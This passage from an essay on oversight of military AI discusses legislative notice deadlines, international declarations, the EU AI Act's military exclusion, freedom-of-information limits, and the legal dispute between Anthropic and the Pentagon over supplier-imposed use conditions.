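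The proposal also tries to solve an older problem, which political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described by comparing two kinds of oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. Patrols, in which legislators go looking for trouble, take a lot of time, so legislators prefer to wait until somebody raises an alarm. A dated notice would serve as the alarm, and the questioning would be a short patrol focused on a known issue.

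Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let these committees see classified material often bar them from examining particular ongoing operations. India's parliamentary defence committee has no comparable legal right to classified briefings. Most of these countries would have to change the law before the 72-hour deadline could apply.

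The biggest weakness is that the duty begins only once the government has made its own internal finding about who is responsible for the deployment, so an executive that never makes the finding never has to send the notice. Malik and colleagues add a separate reporting duty for cases where no notice arrives, but a committee would have trouble enforcing it without knowing that the weapon existed. A safer trigger would be an event that operators can't avoid, such as the order to switch the system on.

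Speed is another problem. The worst of the NotPetya cyberattack, which Russian military hackers launched in 2017, was over well before 72 hours had passed. If an operation begins as soon as a commander authorises it, the notice would report something already done. It could still help, because a committee told on the third day can ask for the logs before anyone deletes them. US law already has a similar rule, which requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within 48 hours about some sensitive military cyber operations.

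Malik and colleagues test their scheme on NotPetya, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. They find no legislative review in any of them. But only Stuxnet, which they attribute to the United States and Israel, involved governments with legislatures able to challenge them. They accept that no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate, and Russia's parliament would hardly have confronted its military intelligence service to enforce such a scheme.

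### Promises between states

International commitments on military AI mostly leave each armed force to check itself. Under the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, states should use methods, data and documentation that are "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration isn't legally binding, and no one inspects the states that endorse it.

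The declaration could still be useful to people inside the states that endorsed it. A legislator in one of them can ask to see the audit, or at least ask the minister to confirm that there was one. If the army's contract gives its auditors no access to training data, the minister will find it hard to explain how the system is auditable.

The February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, showed how reluctant the largest military powers are to make even modest promises. Its outcome document affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged states to test their systems and, where security allowed, to share information about national oversight. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present signed it that day, and the number later passed 40. The United States and China declined. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which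 governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while a rival goes ahead.

That worry is a fair reason to avoid limiting what a weapon can do, but a much weaker reason to avoid audits. An army that learns its detector misses a third of the vehicles in forest has gained knowledge its rival may lack, and the dilemma applies mainly to publishing the result.

The United Nations brought more countries into the discussion through informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Groups such as Human Rights Watch could address governments that would never have invited them to a weapons review. But the exchanges gave nobody the right to inspect a system or demand its logs.

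Allies have more practical leverage, because they can decline to rely on a system they know nothing about. Adversaries don't have this leverage over each other. If enough partners copied Britain's rule on foreign-made AI and asked for the same test results, a supplier that refused would lose sales, and an army that refused would lose joint missions.

### The EU's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it requires the makers and users of high-risk systems to provide much of what a military auditor wants, including technical documentation, logs and human oversight. But Article 2(3) excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Malik and colleagues describe the Act as excluding state actors, which isn't quite right, because the exclusion depends on the AI's purpose. Many public authorities have to follow the Act, while a private company's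 weapon is exempt.

If a company builds the vehicle detector only for the army, the Act doesn't apply. If the company also sells it to a city for managing traffic, the Act covers that civilian use, and the company may have to meet some of its requirements. The army might then benefit, for example by asking for documentation the company has already written. It would still have to get access through the contract, because the Act gives it no right to access for the military version.

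The EU's lawmakers gave two main reasons for excluding military AI from the AI Act: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason is sound for the rules on whom an army may attack, but international law provides no regulator who can ask for the training data. Despite the exclusion, a member state could copy the Act's requirements for records and testing into its own defence law, with secret versions for cleared auditors.

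### Courts and information law

Journalists and campaigners have used freedom of information laws to get documents that armed forces would not have volunteered. The *New York Times* sued to obtain more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of possible civilian deaths from air strikes, mostly in Iraq and Syria, and published them from 2021. Reporters could then look for mistakes that recurred across cases. Similar files on AI-assisted strikes would be far more informative than the public inventories, provided each file named the software.

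Information law can also cover advisers, as Drone Wars UK showed with the British ethics panel. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the National Security Commission on AI. A federal court held in 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for its records, and in 2020 that it also had to follow the law on open meetings. The case let the public see how policy advice took shape, but the commission did not operate any weapons.

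Exemptions in freedom of information laws cover most of what an auditor would want. American agencies can withhold properly classified information. Britain's defence ministry can withhold information that would be likely to harm the country's defence, if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The British exemption for material from the intelligence agencies is absolute, so it applies without this public interest test. It could therefore be harder to get information about a model that combines army video with intelligence reports than about one that uses video alone. When the software belongs to a supplier, officials can also refuse requests to protect trade secrets.

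Judges can check a claim of secrecy by reading the document themselves, but they often don't. In 1948 a US bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to release. The Supreme Court took the Air Force's side in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained few details of the equipment. Later courts rejected the families' claim that the government had committed fraud. But if a judge had read the report privately, the widows might have learned about the maintenance failures much sooner.

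A similar dispute over an AI accident would be harder to settle, since a judge might not know which parts of a log could help an enemy. The court could appoint a technical expert with a security clearance to read it. Victims of a strike would probably struggle to get a court to examine the log, because US law bars many compensation claims over combat in wartime, and courts are reluctant to second-guess military decisions.

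### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can refuse before anyone has used the system, a power that courts and auditors lack. Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for "any lawful use". When Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

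In February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems.

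Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. A commander can't stop mid-mission to ask a vendor whether a use is acceptable.

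The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

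The majority's concern has merit, because an army needs to know that the detector it flies is the one it tested. But almost every company that updates its own model has some influence over it, including companies that accept any lawful use. An army can address this by keeping its own copy of the model and requiring notice of each change, whatever the supplier thinks about autonomous weapons.

### Is a company's refusal a legitimate check?

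One reason to let companies set conditions is that a developer may have seen its model fail in ways the buyer has not. By refusing to sell the model for a particular use, the developer gives the buyer a warning it can't overlook. The army can still buy from another supplier, so the refusal doesn't give the company control over the army.

But voters can't remove a company's board. The company might drop its conditions when it needs the revenue, or add new ones because its staff dislike a particular war. Its limits also apply only to its own customers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so one firm's refusal may affect which model the armed forces use more than how they use it. Once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier may have no way to check whether its users are following the contract.

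The Pentagon is right in principle that the law should decide, but its position would be more convincing if the law covered more. No US statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and the main rules on them come from a directive that the president has told the Pentagon to rewrite. "Any lawful use" therefore permits whatever Congress has not forbidden. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would address both of Anthropic's concerns. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the act would explicitly prohibit the department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and that it also deals with lethal autonomous weapons that have no human involvement.

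Until Congress acts, a supplier's conditions are a reasonable stopgap if the supplier states them publicly before signing and cannot change them during the contract. The supplier should be free to decline the next contract, but not to degrade a system that troops are already using. The government should be free to buy from someone else. Punishing a company for refusing is different, because it may discourage other suppliers from reporting faults they find, such as a model that confuses ambulances with troop carriers.
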